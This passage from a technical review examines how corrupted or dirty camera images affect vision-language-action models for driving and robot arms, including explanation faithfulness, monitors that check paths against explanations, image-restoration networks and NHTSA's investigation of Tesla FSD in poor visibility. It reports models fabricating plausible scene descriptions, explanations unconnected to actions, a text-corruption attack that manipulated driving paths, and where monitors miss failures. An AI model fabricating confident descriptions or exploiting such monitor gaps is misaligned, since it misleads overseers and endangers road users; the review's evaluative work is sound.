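| Heavy noise | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
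| Severe noise | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The eight corruptions gave 15,968 comparisons with clean runs. The path shifted by an average of 4.1 metres in the 10,525 comparisons where the explanation stayed the same, and by 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as much, in the 5,443 where it changed.

The published formula for these figures squares the distance between the two paths at each of the 64 points, adds the squares and takes the square root, so the result isn't an average distance. Two paths that are always 1 metre apart have a shift of √64, or 8 metres. A shift of 21.8 metres means a steady gap of 2.7 metres, and a shift of 4.1 metres means a steady gap of 0.5 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any shift above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes, but a steady gap of just over 0.6 metres would produce a shift that large.

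A shift in the path doesn't necessarily make it less accurate, either. Suppose the car brakes slightly early on the clean path and ends up 2 metres behind its recorded position, but brakes late on the corrupted path and ends up 2 metres ahead. The two paths end 4 metres apart, but both have an error of 2 metres. This helps explain how severe noise could shift most paths by more than 5 metres while adding only 0.30 metres to the mean error. The paper doesn't report mean error separately for changed and unchanged explanations, so the 5.3-fold increase applies only to the path shift.

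Writing an explanation seemed to help the model plan. When the researchers cut the explanation off after one token, the mean error across clean and corrupted images rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. But the explanation helped as much on clean images as under severe noise, so there is little sign that it specifically protects against bad images. Cutting the text may also have disrupted the model in ways unrelated to reasoning, since it normally plans with a full explanation.

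### What the 0.99 correlation relates

Priyadershi and Frtunikj report a correlation of 0.99 between changed explanations and path shifts, but it comes from only eight points, one per corruption. Each point pairs the share of explanations that changed with the average path shift. For individual comparisons, the correlation was 0.53. Squaring that gives 0.28, so whether the explanation changed accounts for about 28% of the variation in path shift. A web summary of their paper, *Why self-driving AI fails when cameras fog up* (2026), calls explanation consistency "a 0.99-correlation proxy for actual safety", which is a much broader claim than these results support.

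Averaging can produce this difference. Suppose that, under every corruption, the shift averages 21.8 metres when the explanation changes and 4.1 metres when it doesn't. The average shift would then be 0.2 × 21.8 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 7.6 metres for a corruption that changes 20% of explanations, and 13 metres for one that changes 50%. All the corruptions would lie on a straight line, with a correlation of 1, however much the individual scenes varied.

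The study also didn't measure safety. The model planned a path from recorded images, but no car drove that path, so there were no collisions or road departures to count. The paper's conclusion that explanation consistency is a proxy for planning safety therefore goes beyond its data.

In a follow-up, *When and How Severely* (2026), the same researchers found almost no relation between how much of an explanation's text changed and the size of the shift. A partly edited explanation came with as large a shift as a complete rewrite. The type of driving action stayed the same in 71% of changed explanations, so most changes did not replace one action with another, such as stopping with driving on.

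The traffic situation also mattered. At stop signals, 11.8% of changed explanations came with path shifts in the two largest groups, which averaged 76 and 124 metres, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. Switching between stopping and continuing moves the end of the path a long way, so mistakes at a signal can be large even if the model usually copes well with noise there.

### Good answers without an image

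A model can also give a plausible answer that barely depends on the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested for this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and 19,200 images. They gave 12 vision-language models clean images, images with 15 kinds of corruption, and completely black images. The questions covered what other road users were doing, what they would do next, what the car should do, and how it was moving. GPT-3.5 scored the answers out of 100 by comparing them with reference answers.

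Two of the corruptions imitate contamination, one by adding transparent droplets and blur, and the other by blurring the image inside a random ellipse. GPT-4o's average score on planning questions was 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones, so it can't have been getting much of its score from the images.

Multiple-choice questions about whether an object was going ahead, turning left or turning right give a clearer picture, because they have a single right answer:

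| | Correct with clean image | Correct with black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| People | 93.3% | – |

The question contains clues, because it names the camera and gives the object's coordinates in the image. An object near the middle of the front camera's view is probably a vehicle in the same lane, and such vehicles usually go straight ahead. The model can then add a reason that fits this answer, for example that the car is in the centre of its lane and faces forward. Xie and colleagues gave one model black images and found that its answers depended on the object's position as stated in the question.

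A model can also get questions right by giving a common answer. In the older question set that DriveBench builds on, 78.6% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going ahead". The researchers rebalanced the questions, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" regardless of the image and got half of the questions about other objects right. GPT-4o scored only about 9 points higher.

The selection of questions may have favoured GPT-4o. The researchers preferred questions that it could answer correctly, reasoning that the image must then contain enough information. But in their own results, GPT-4o answered just as many correctly without an image, which undermines that inference.

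The models with the largest drops may have behaved better than their scores suggest. Guessing at random among three options would be right about 33% of the time, but Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B scored well below that with black images. They may have replied that they couldn't tell, which would be the right response but would be scored as an error.

Fabricated answers can look convincing. In one example, simulated water splashes hid a cyclist and a red light. GPT-4o listed traffic signals "visible in the distance", and two other models listed traffic lights and pedestrians. These answers scored 58 to 60 out of 100. Because the scene did contain a traffic light, checking the answers against the real scene would not reveal that the models could not see it.

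The models could sometimes recognise bad images, but usually mentioned the problem only if the question did. When the question mentioned water on the lens, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by 37 points. Across the corruptions, mentioning the problem made its answers more doubtful, and it sometimes answered that the image didn't show enough to tell. When asked which corruption was present, GPT-4o identified 57% of weather and lighting problems but only 29% of splashes and lens obstructions. InternVL2 did best on these last two, identifying 51%. A car would do better with a dedicated soiling detector. These models are old by late 2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

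### Changed, false and unfaithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the path, even if it is false. For example, a model that misses a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and drives on may have given a faithful but false explanation. Faithfulness and truth are both separate from whether the text changes when the lens gets dirty.

Suppose a pedestrian is in the road and mud lands on the lens:

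| Explanation, clean → muddy | Path with muddy lens | Problem | Does the text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow for pedestrian" → "Road is clear" | Keeps going | False explanation | Yes |
| "Road is clear" → "Road is clear" | Keeps going | False explanation both times | No |
| "Slow for pedestrian" → "Slow for pedestrian" | Keeps going | Path contradicts explanation | No |
| "Slow for pedestrian" → "Slow for person ahead" | Slows down | None | Yes |

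An alarm based on changed text would detect the first case, miss the second and third, and go off needlessly in the fourth. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested such an alarm, counting a path shift above 5 metres as a dangerous event. It caught 65% of these events and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other comparisons. By these figures, the explanation stayed word for word the same in about 2,500 of roughly 7,000 large shifts.

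The alarm worked best when the damage was mild. With slight noise, it caught 79% of large shifts and had a false-alarm rate of 4%. With severe noise, it caught 63% and the false-alarm rate was 27%. About 85% of the alarms under severe noise were correct, but an alarm that went off at random would have been right 71% of the time, because that share of the paths shifted by more than 5 metres.

A car also has no clean copy of the image to compare against. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, or training a small program to recognise explanations that tend to come with large shifts. The first method might detect a sudden splash, but it is less likely to detect dried mud, because a model that overlooks the same pedestrian in every frame can keep writing that the road is clear.

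The model's wording gives little sign that its images are corrupted. In one example, severe noise changed an instruction to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead into one to stay in lane because nothing needed attention. The model wrote that the lane was clear with much the same certainty whether the images were clean or corrupted.

Explanations can be unreliable even when no damage is added to the camera images. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026) examined 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1 and found that the explanations matched the scene only 42.5% of the time and missed 94 pedestrians. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) also reports that plausible explanations can have little connection to the scene or to what the car does. The paper describes training a second model to detect these inconsistencies. Using that model's output to train the driving model made the explanations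 more consistent and the driving more robust to unfamiliar conditions.

Most of the evidence that explanations can warn of a degraded camera comes from comparing a model's explanations for clean and degraded copies of the same images. A car can't make that comparison because it has no clean copy, yet a fluent explanation could hide a bad view on any drive.

### Explanations in closed-loop simulation

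The tests so far are open-loop, meaning the model's choices don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop simulation, the car follows the planned path and its cameras show the result. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) points out that only closed-loop tests can show small planning errors building up. A car that drifts slightly left gets a slightly different view, which may lead to another error.

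In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, in closed-loop simulations built from real drives and checked 150 explanations and paths by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't in the scene or that the images didn't clearly show. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so these aren't typical failure rates.

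Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 came with a path that didn't match. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). The researchers then built a monitor that compares each path with its explanation, using the road's lanes to interpret the path. It could, for instance, flag a path that turns into the kerb when the explanation was that the car would change lanes.

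This monitor is more practical than comparing two explanations because it doesn't need a clean image. It would catch the third case in the table, where the path doesn't include the slowdown described in the text. It can't catch a false explanation that matches the path, such as "road is clear" followed by driving straight on. Yu and colleagues also report frequent false alarms, and some unsafe paths that matched their explanations.

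A match doesn't prove that the explanation influenced the path, because the model could have produced both from the image separately. Researchers can test for influence by changing the explanation and checking whether the path changes too. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that the explanations of a model called ORION closely matched its actions but had no effect on them. Alpamayo 1.5's explanations matched its actions less closely but did affect them. A monitor that measured only agreement would have rated ORION's explanations as more trustworthy. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) relays a similar warning that no single measure can settle whether an explanation is faithful.

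The influence of text on Alpamayo's path can also be a weakness. Monteuuis and Houmansadr (2026) corrupted the text that Alpamayo models receive and manipulated the path in up to 72% of attempts in closed-loop simulation, which led to more collisions. They did not alter the camera images, so a closed-loop test of how lens dirt affects both the explanation and the driving is still the obvious missing experiment.

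### Dirt placed over a hazard

The closest test of lens dirt on this type of model is an open-loop test that measures paths, not explanations. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) collected 691 scenes from nuScenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in the car's way. They added either a blurred, dark disc to imitate dirt or a film of water, or a bright spot to imitate glare. In one version the disc or spot covered the road user, and in the other it was equally strong and at the same height in the image but off to one side.

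Placing the damage either over a road user or off to the side separates two effects that corrupting the whole image combines. When the damage was off to the side, the planned path stayed about the same. When it covered the road user, the path changed. AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or increased it, and AutoVLA's planned paths led to more collisions, while Qwen-Drive slowed down. In one scene with a pedestrian 11.6 metres ahead, the plan accelerated and reached the pedestrian when a dark disc covered the person, but hardly changed when the same disc was elsewhere.

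AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA treated a hidden area much like an empty one, which is especially dangerous. If such a model also wrote that the road was clear, its explanation would match its planned path, and a monitor comparing the two would raise no alarm. Qwen-Drive's caution shows that models can avoid this mistake, but its planned paths had more collisions in fog, which weakened the whole image without hiding any one part.

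Sudden damage did little harm if the model still had clean frames from the previous 1.5 seconds. Guo and Song used this to design a repair that needs no training. It stores the last clean frame and looks for areas that have since become overexposed or lost their texture. It fills small areas from the stored frame, and if more than a quarter of the image is damaged, it uses the whole stored frame. The repair reduced collisions in the conditions that had harmed each model.

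When the damage lasted longer, the stored frame was 2 seconds old. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 metres in that time. The stored frame keeps getting older as long as the dirt stays on the lens, and if the lens was already dirty when the drive began, there is no clean frame to use.

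## Robot arms guided by degraded cameras

Vision-language-action models also control robot arms, and researchers have tested many of them in closed loops with damaged images. A typical task is to put a bowl on a plate. Most of the robots have one camera that shows the whole table and another on the wrist that shows the gripper up close.

### How a small visual error can grow

π0.5, an open model from the company Physical Intelligence, appears in most of these tests. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, list its inputs as two camera images, the state of the arm's joints and a written instruction. From these it calculates the next 50 small movements. The robot makes some of them (ten, in one benchmark), the cameras take new images, and the model calculates again.

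Suppose a smear makes a cup appear two centimetres too far to the left. The gripper goes to the wrong place and knocks the cup over. The next image shows a fallen cup, which may be new to the model if its training recordings only show people doing the task correctly. The arm's next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can lead to an even less familiar image.

If 99% of steps go right and a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. An arm that corrects nine out of ten errors has an effective success rate of 99.9% per step, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps to about 90%. Errors caused by one smear may also cluster in the same runs, leaving more runs free of errors.

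A camera-guided arm does worse if one error makes the next more likely. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that errors can grow with the square of the task's length when a model learns only from fixed recordings, but grow only in proportion to the length when it can practise during training. For example, if an arm has a 0.1% chance of making its first error at each step, and every step after that error is also wrong, it averages about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200. If it recovers at once, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2.

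Small movement errors can make a robot fail its task. Guo and colleagues gave π0, the predecessor of π0.5, clean images but added noise to its movement commands. Noise of 2.5% of the allowed range cut its success rate from 96% to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how an error develops over time. They froze the wrist camera's image at the start of a run and compared the direction of each movement with that in a clean run. The directions were almost identical for the first 20 steps but typically unrelated between steps 50 and 79. Part of this divergence comes from the frozen image getting older, which wouldn't happen with a smear on a working camera.

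### Splashes and covered areas in simulation

The broadest test is *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths to LIBERO, a public set of simulated household tasks. Seven models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without a disturbance and in 40% to 63% of runs with one. Only ten of the disturbances affect the camera or its images. The rest change the instruction, the joint readings, the movement commands or the objects. With the visual disturbances alone, the models succeeded in 31% to 61% of runs.

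The worst disturbance was "occlusion", under which the models kept 32.7% of their clean success on average. The name could suggest an object standing in front of the target, but the software covers part of the camera image with a random polygon. That makes it a rough stand-in for opaque mud. A separate "splash" test puts simulated water, milk, coffee or juice on the image. The results for five of the models were:

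| Model | Clean | Light JPEG compression | Splash over 5%, 17%, 36% of image | Polygon over 10%, 20%, 40% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 70.5%, 66.0%, 53.5% | 62.0%, 45.0%, 21.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 64.5% | 63.5%, 56.0%, 49.5% | 52.0%, 42.0%, 19.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 61.5% | 58.5%, 55.0%, 55.0% | 57.0%, 41.5%, 20.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 70.0% | 52.0%, 38.5%, 26.0% | 41.5%, 17.5%, 7.5% |
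| UniVLA | 79.0% | 50.5% | 39.0%, 20.0%, 9.5% | 28.0%, 18.0%, 8.0% |

Something besides the disturbances probably differed between the clean and disturbed runs in LIBERO-MOR. JPEG compression at the quality tested is barely visible, yet it lowered every model's score in the table by more than 20 points. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compressed images much more heavily, and π0.5 lost less than 2 points on average. In LIBERO-MOR, even the mildest version of each of the 22 disturbances cut π0.5's success rate to between 60% and 76%.

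Comparing one disturbance with another is therefore safer than comparing either with the clean score. π0.5 scored 4 points lower with the smallest splash than with light compression, and 53 points lower with the largest polygon. In four of the five models, splashes did much less harm than polygons of about the same size. The tests on car cameras suggested that the area covered matters more than the substance, but here it evidently mattered a lot whether any of the scene showed through.

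### Moved cameras and learned positions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0's success fell from 94.2% to 15.8% under a "camera" disturbance, which moves the table camera to a new viewpoint and does not simulate dirt. Under "noise", which covers blur and similar image damage, π0 still succeeded 79.4% of the time.

Fei and colleagues also found that success dropped sharply when they moved the target objects, and that the models tended to go for the original object even when the instruction named a different one. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects usually are. An arm with a dirty camera might therefore complete a familiar task by reaching for the usual place, but fail in a kitchen where people move things around.

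The researchers also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of disturbances. A disturbance that reduces the success rate to 80% of normal and another that reduces it to 70% would together reduce it to 56% if their effects were independent. The model consistently did worse than such calculations predict. Tests of one fault at a time may therefore overestimate how well a robot works with, say, a dirty lens in poor light.

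### Heavier damage and longer tasks

Fu and colleagues tested five models using corruptions from the ImageNet-C family at severities 3 to 5. At severity 5, π0.5's average success rate was 62% to 76% on three sets of short tasks and 48% on a set of longer ones, such as putting two items in a basket. Four of the five models lost the most on the long tasks. The fifth, OpenVLA, was already failing at least 83% of the time on every set.

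If a long task amounts to two short ones in a row, it will fail more often than either one alone, even if early errors don't affect later steps. Squaring π0.5's average short-task success rate for each corruption and averaging the results gives an expected long-task success rate of 58%. The actual rate was 10 points lower. But with clean images, the actual rate was also 5 points below the expected 97%. The shortfall with corrupted images is therefore only weak evidence that early errors make later ones more likely, since the long tasks may just be harder.

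The kind of damage made a much bigger difference. π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 99% of runs with severity 5 "spatter", which imitates splashes on a lens, but in only 0% to 2% with the heaviest Gaussian blur. Spatter did cut the success rate of VLA-Adapter, a much smaller model, from 97% to 6% on one set of short tasks.

### When one camera fails completely

Suh and colleagues either blacked out one camera's image, as if something covered the whole lens, or froze it. With the table camera black from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of simulated runs and GR00T in 51.6%. With the wrist camera black, the figures were 13.1% and 12.2%. Success rates were lower with a frozen image, at most 9.3% for the table camera and 3.6% for the wrist camera. This is probably because a frozen image shows the arm somewhere it no longer is, while a black one doesn't show it at all.

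The failures also differed in how much harm they could do. In one set of tasks, π0.5 with a black wrist camera displaced other objects in 5.3% of runs and never pressed hard on anything for long. With a frozen wrist camera, it displaced objects in 42.7% of runs and exerted more than 100 newtons for several steps in 36%. Success rates don't measure this difference and, like the violation counts for Apollo, give no credit for stopping safely.

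On a real arm, the π0.5 model put a block in a bowl in all ten trials with both cameras working. It succeeded nine times when the table camera's image was black and five times when it was frozen, but never when the wrist camera had either fault. A version trained without joint readings failed every trial with a faulty table camera. Joint readings can replace some of what a camera shows about the arm, but they don't indicate where the block is.

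### Restoring the image before it reaches the model

Software can try to repair the images from a dirty lens when cleaning it isn't practical. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) put a separate network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer, between the camera and the control model. This network repairs a damaged image in 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the control model needs no retraining.

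The researchers recorded one successful run of each task and made damaged copies of the frames. They then trained the network to reproduce the originals, with a penalty for wrong pixel values, another for wrong structure, and a small one whenever a second network could tell the repair from a real image. They tested it on LIBERO's long tasks and on Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks. The success rates without and with restoration were:

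| Damage | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% → 89% | 43% → 33% | 58% → 47% |
| Water drops | 68% → 87% | 11% → 15% | 40% → 43% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% → 89% | 16% → 11% | 33% → 41% |
| Noise | 87% → 79% | 13% → 4% | 28% → 35% |
| Black lines over 20% of image | 62% → 89% | 1% → 15% | 20% → 41% |
| Black lines over 50% of image | 2% → 87% | 0% → 3% | 21% → 32% |

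Restoration almost eliminated the effect of water drops on π0.5 but helped SmolVLA, a smaller model, only slightly. π0.5 did worse on noisy images after restoration, though the paper lists that result among the recoveries. Restoration also lowered SmolVLA's performance on clean images by 10 or 11 points. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest using it only when damage is detected. A soiling detector could do the detecting.

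The test also favoured the network, which had trained on the same tasks and the same five kinds of damage, with a separate version for each benchmark. The drops were only blurred, semi-transparent circles.

### Whether restoration invents detail

The black square is the most revealing case because nothing behind it reaches the network, so that part of the repaired image is a guess. In these tests the guess was good enough to bring π0.5 back to 89%, probably because the network had learned from the same tasks what usually appears in the middle of the picture.

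The training method encourages such guesses. The penalty for wrong pixel values depends on the absolute error, so on its own it is lowest when each hidden pixel takes the median of the values that fit the visible surroundings. If a mug stood in the hidden spot in 60% of the matching training images, the network would minimize this penalty by painting a mug every time. The penalty for unrealistic images discourages a grey blur, which would at least look doubtful. If a person put a hand in the hidden spot, the repaired image could show an empty table.

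The researchers counted completed tasks but did not test unexpected objects behind the damage, so the size of this risk is unknown. The earlier attempt to repair street photographs with an image generator shows that the risk is real. A control model that has memorised usual positions would be unlikely to expose a false repair, because the repaired image would match those positions. Water drops that let some light through leave less of the image to guess.

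Fang and colleagues argue that image repair should be judged by whether it helps the task, not only by how faithful the image looks. Their network picks one of several specialised repair programs for each frame. The tests on a real arm used motion blur and dim, noisy images, not dirt. These conditions cut the success rate of a π0.5-type model from 100% to at most 10% on two tasks, and repair raised it to between 75% and 95%.

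One version trained for the real arm weights errors on the gripper and task objects five times as heavily as errors elsewhere. That makes sense for grasping, but it means training does less to correct mistakes about everything else. The simulation version replaces everything except the robot and task objects with a plain background. If a hand counted as background, this step would erase it even from a clean image.

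### Changing the model instead

Guo and colleagues made π0 itself more tolerant through RobustVLA, a training method that teaches it to produce the same movements from clean and damaged inputs. At each step, the program picks the kind of damage with the highest value of:

extra error caused by the damage + a × √(ln n ÷ k)

In this formula, n is the number of training steps so far, k is the number of times the program has picked this kind of damage, and a sets how much it explores. With a = 1 and 1,000 steps, a kind picked 20 times gets a bonus of 0.59, and one picked 500 times gets 0.12. The program therefore concentrates on harmful damage but keeps checking the other kinds.

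With simulated dead pixels, success rose from 20.8% to 93.8%, but only to 78.5% without the selection rule. Success under clean conditions barely changed, at 95.5% compared with 96.0%. The method also trains on slightly wrong movements, which addresses the growth of errors more directly. With a constant bias added to the arm's commands, the method raised success from 23.0% to 42.3%. However, these results may not carry over to a muddy lens, because the training included the same kinds of image damage as the test, and none of them imitated dirt.

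StableVLA needs no damaged images for training. Fu and colleagues started from VLA-Adapter and changed the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. The encoder represents each part of the image as a list of numbers, and the new layer measures which of these numbers rise and fall together across the image. It gives less weight to those that vary on their own, which are assumed to be mostly noise. A parallel path keeps the fine detail needed for precise movements. At severity 5, average success on the four LIBERO sets ranged from 45% to 82%, compared with 26% to 59% before the change.

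A smear doesn't fit that theory especially well, because it changes neighbouring parts of the image together. But Fu and colleagues also tested real contamination. They put oil or a plastic cover on a camera lens of a two-armed robot and ran four tasks ten times each:

| Model | Clean lens | Oil | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| StableVLA | 60.0% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
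| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 35.0% | 20.0% |

The paper emphasises that StableVLA's success rate fell the least. But π0.5 completed more tasks with oil on the lens, and slightly more with the cover, because it started from a much higher success rate. With 40 trials per figure, chance could explain those gaps. StableVLA's improvement over VLA-Adapter with the plastic cover is more convincing, and it came without any dirty training images. The restoration and RobustVLA experiments did not contaminate a real lens, so they can't show whether either method would do better.

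## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust: the US safety investigation

A car that drives with cameras alone needs to detect when their images are too poor to use. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates using camera images while a human driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating nine crashes in which FSD was on shortly before impact and glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the images. One crash killed a pedestrian. NHTSA can order a recall, unlike the NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash and can only make recommendations.

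The investigation concerns reduced visibility, not dirt on the lens. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear, such as particles in the air or bright lights. The definition excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with, and bright light that the camera can correct for by adjusting its exposure. Like dirt, fog and glare can hide a road user from the software, and sunlight worsens the haze from a dirty lens.

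### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). It upgraded this to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this second stage involves deeper technical testing and comparisons with other carmakers, and NHTSA typically finishes it within 18 months. The agency then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. Electrek is a news site about electric vehicles and openly criticizes Tesla's camera-only design.

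| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Crashes with injuries | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | FSD doesn't react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD doesn't detect that its vision is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

The 2026 figures are inconsistent because they list two crashes with injuries but only one injured person. NHTSA may have counted the fatal crash as an injury crash too, although it counted fatal and injury crashes separately in 2024. Electrek reports one injury, which matches the number of people injured but not the number of injury crashes.

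The vehicle count grew partly because the later figure includes 2025 and 2026 models. The count of nine crashes includes seven from media reports or the crash reports that carmakers must file under a federal order, and two from Tesla. NHTSA's *OPENING RESUME ODI REPORT IDENTIFICATION NUMBERS* (2026) lists no complaints from car owners.

The 2026 wording of the alleged defect is narrower than the 2024 version, under which driving badly in fog could have counted as the defect. It concerns whether FSD detects the problem and hands control to the driver in time, so a system that sees poorly in fog could still be acceptable if it reliably warned the driver.

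In addition to the nine crashes, NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Two letters from Tesla, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), show that the agency requested data on 22 incidents in December 2025 and on 8 in March 2026. These groups of incidents may overlap, and some incidents may be unrelated to visibility.

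### Late alerts and missing vehicles

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These failures have different causes. A degradation detector may rate a bad image as good, or it may detect the problem too late for the driver to react.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 24-part letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, could help separate the two. For each crash, Tesla must list the visibility alerts during that drive, including any the car generated but didn't show the driver, and the time between the last alert and the impact. A crash counts if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the driver then grabbed the wheel or FSD switched itself off. The 2024 request used 30 seconds.

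Tesla's earlier answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA says that in each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency doesn't say how many there were, and its wording doesn't extend the finding to all nine crashes, although Electrek's account suggests that the finding covers them all.

The fix depends on whether FSD lost track of a vehicle or never detected it. If FSD had tracked the vehicle before glare hid it, the software could have kept it in the world model for a few seconds, much as Motro and Ghosh's tracker did with a vehicle that its detector kept missing. If FSD never detected the vehicle, it had no track to keep, and only an earlier alert, a lower speed or another sensor could have helped.

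Object detection and degradation detection can fail together because both depend on the same cameras. The degradation detector may misclassify the glare that hides a vehicle as a pale stretch of road.

The crashes don't show how often FSD fails to detect poor visibility. If an alert comes early enough for the driver to avoid a crash, there is no crash report to count. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many of those miles were in fog, dust or glare.

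### Tesla's update and the under-reporting problem

Tesla's cars once used radar as well as cameras. When the company began to remove radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an improved version of the detection system the next day.

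The timing suggests that the crash, or the need to report it, prompted the work, but NHTSA gives no reason. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a much weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, since an alert one second earlier might affect a crash without giving the driver enough time to stop. The public documents don't give Tesla's reason for leaving out the other six. The updated software may still have missed the poor visibility in those crashes, or the cars may have recorded too little data to tell. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one.

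Nine may also be an undercount. Tesla told the agency that problems with its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit of crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Because the deadline depends on when the company learned of a crash, the seven-month gap between the fatal crash and Tesla's report doesn't by itself prove that Tesla broke the rule.

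### How early a warning has to come

In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to break down the timing of the warning process. The intervals include how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it switches off. Tesla must also describe any braking or steering by the car before it hands over control.

A simple calculation shows how much time a driver needs. If the obstacle is stationary and the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, then:

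warning time needed = reaction time + speed ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 30 metres per second (67 mph), with braking at 7 m/s², the second term is 2.1 seconds. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs a warning 3.6 seconds before impact, when the obstacle is 109 metres away. A driver who needs 3 seconds to look up and understand the situation needs it at 154 metres. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², these distances grow to about 158 and 203 metres.

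In thick fog, a warning about the obstacle itself comes too late. If neither the driver nor the cameras can see beyond 50 metres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second can't stop in time, because it needs 64 metres even if the driver reacts instantly. To stop within 50 metres with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, it can travel at no more than about 18 metres per second (40 mph). FSD therefore has to slow the car or alert the driver when the fog begins, before any obstacle appears.

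Tesla may have moved in this direction. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, controls the car's speed better in bad weather. The article is labelled as AI-generated and gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence that the problem is smaller now.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

Tesla could get earlier warnings by making the detector more sensitive. NHTSA's questions indicate that an alert appears when a confidence value crosses a threshold. Moving that threshold to reduce missed warnings would increase false alarms.

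Take 100,000 one-minute stretches of driving, and suppose that the camera images are too poor to use in 100 of them. These invented figures compare two settings:

| Setting | Bad stretches detected | Bad stretches missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Strict | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

The sensitive setting gives a false alarm in only 2% of good stretches, but good stretches are so common that about 21 of every 22 alerts are false. Drivers would probably start to ignore them. Slowing down at each alert would also cause the kind of needless braking that Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent.

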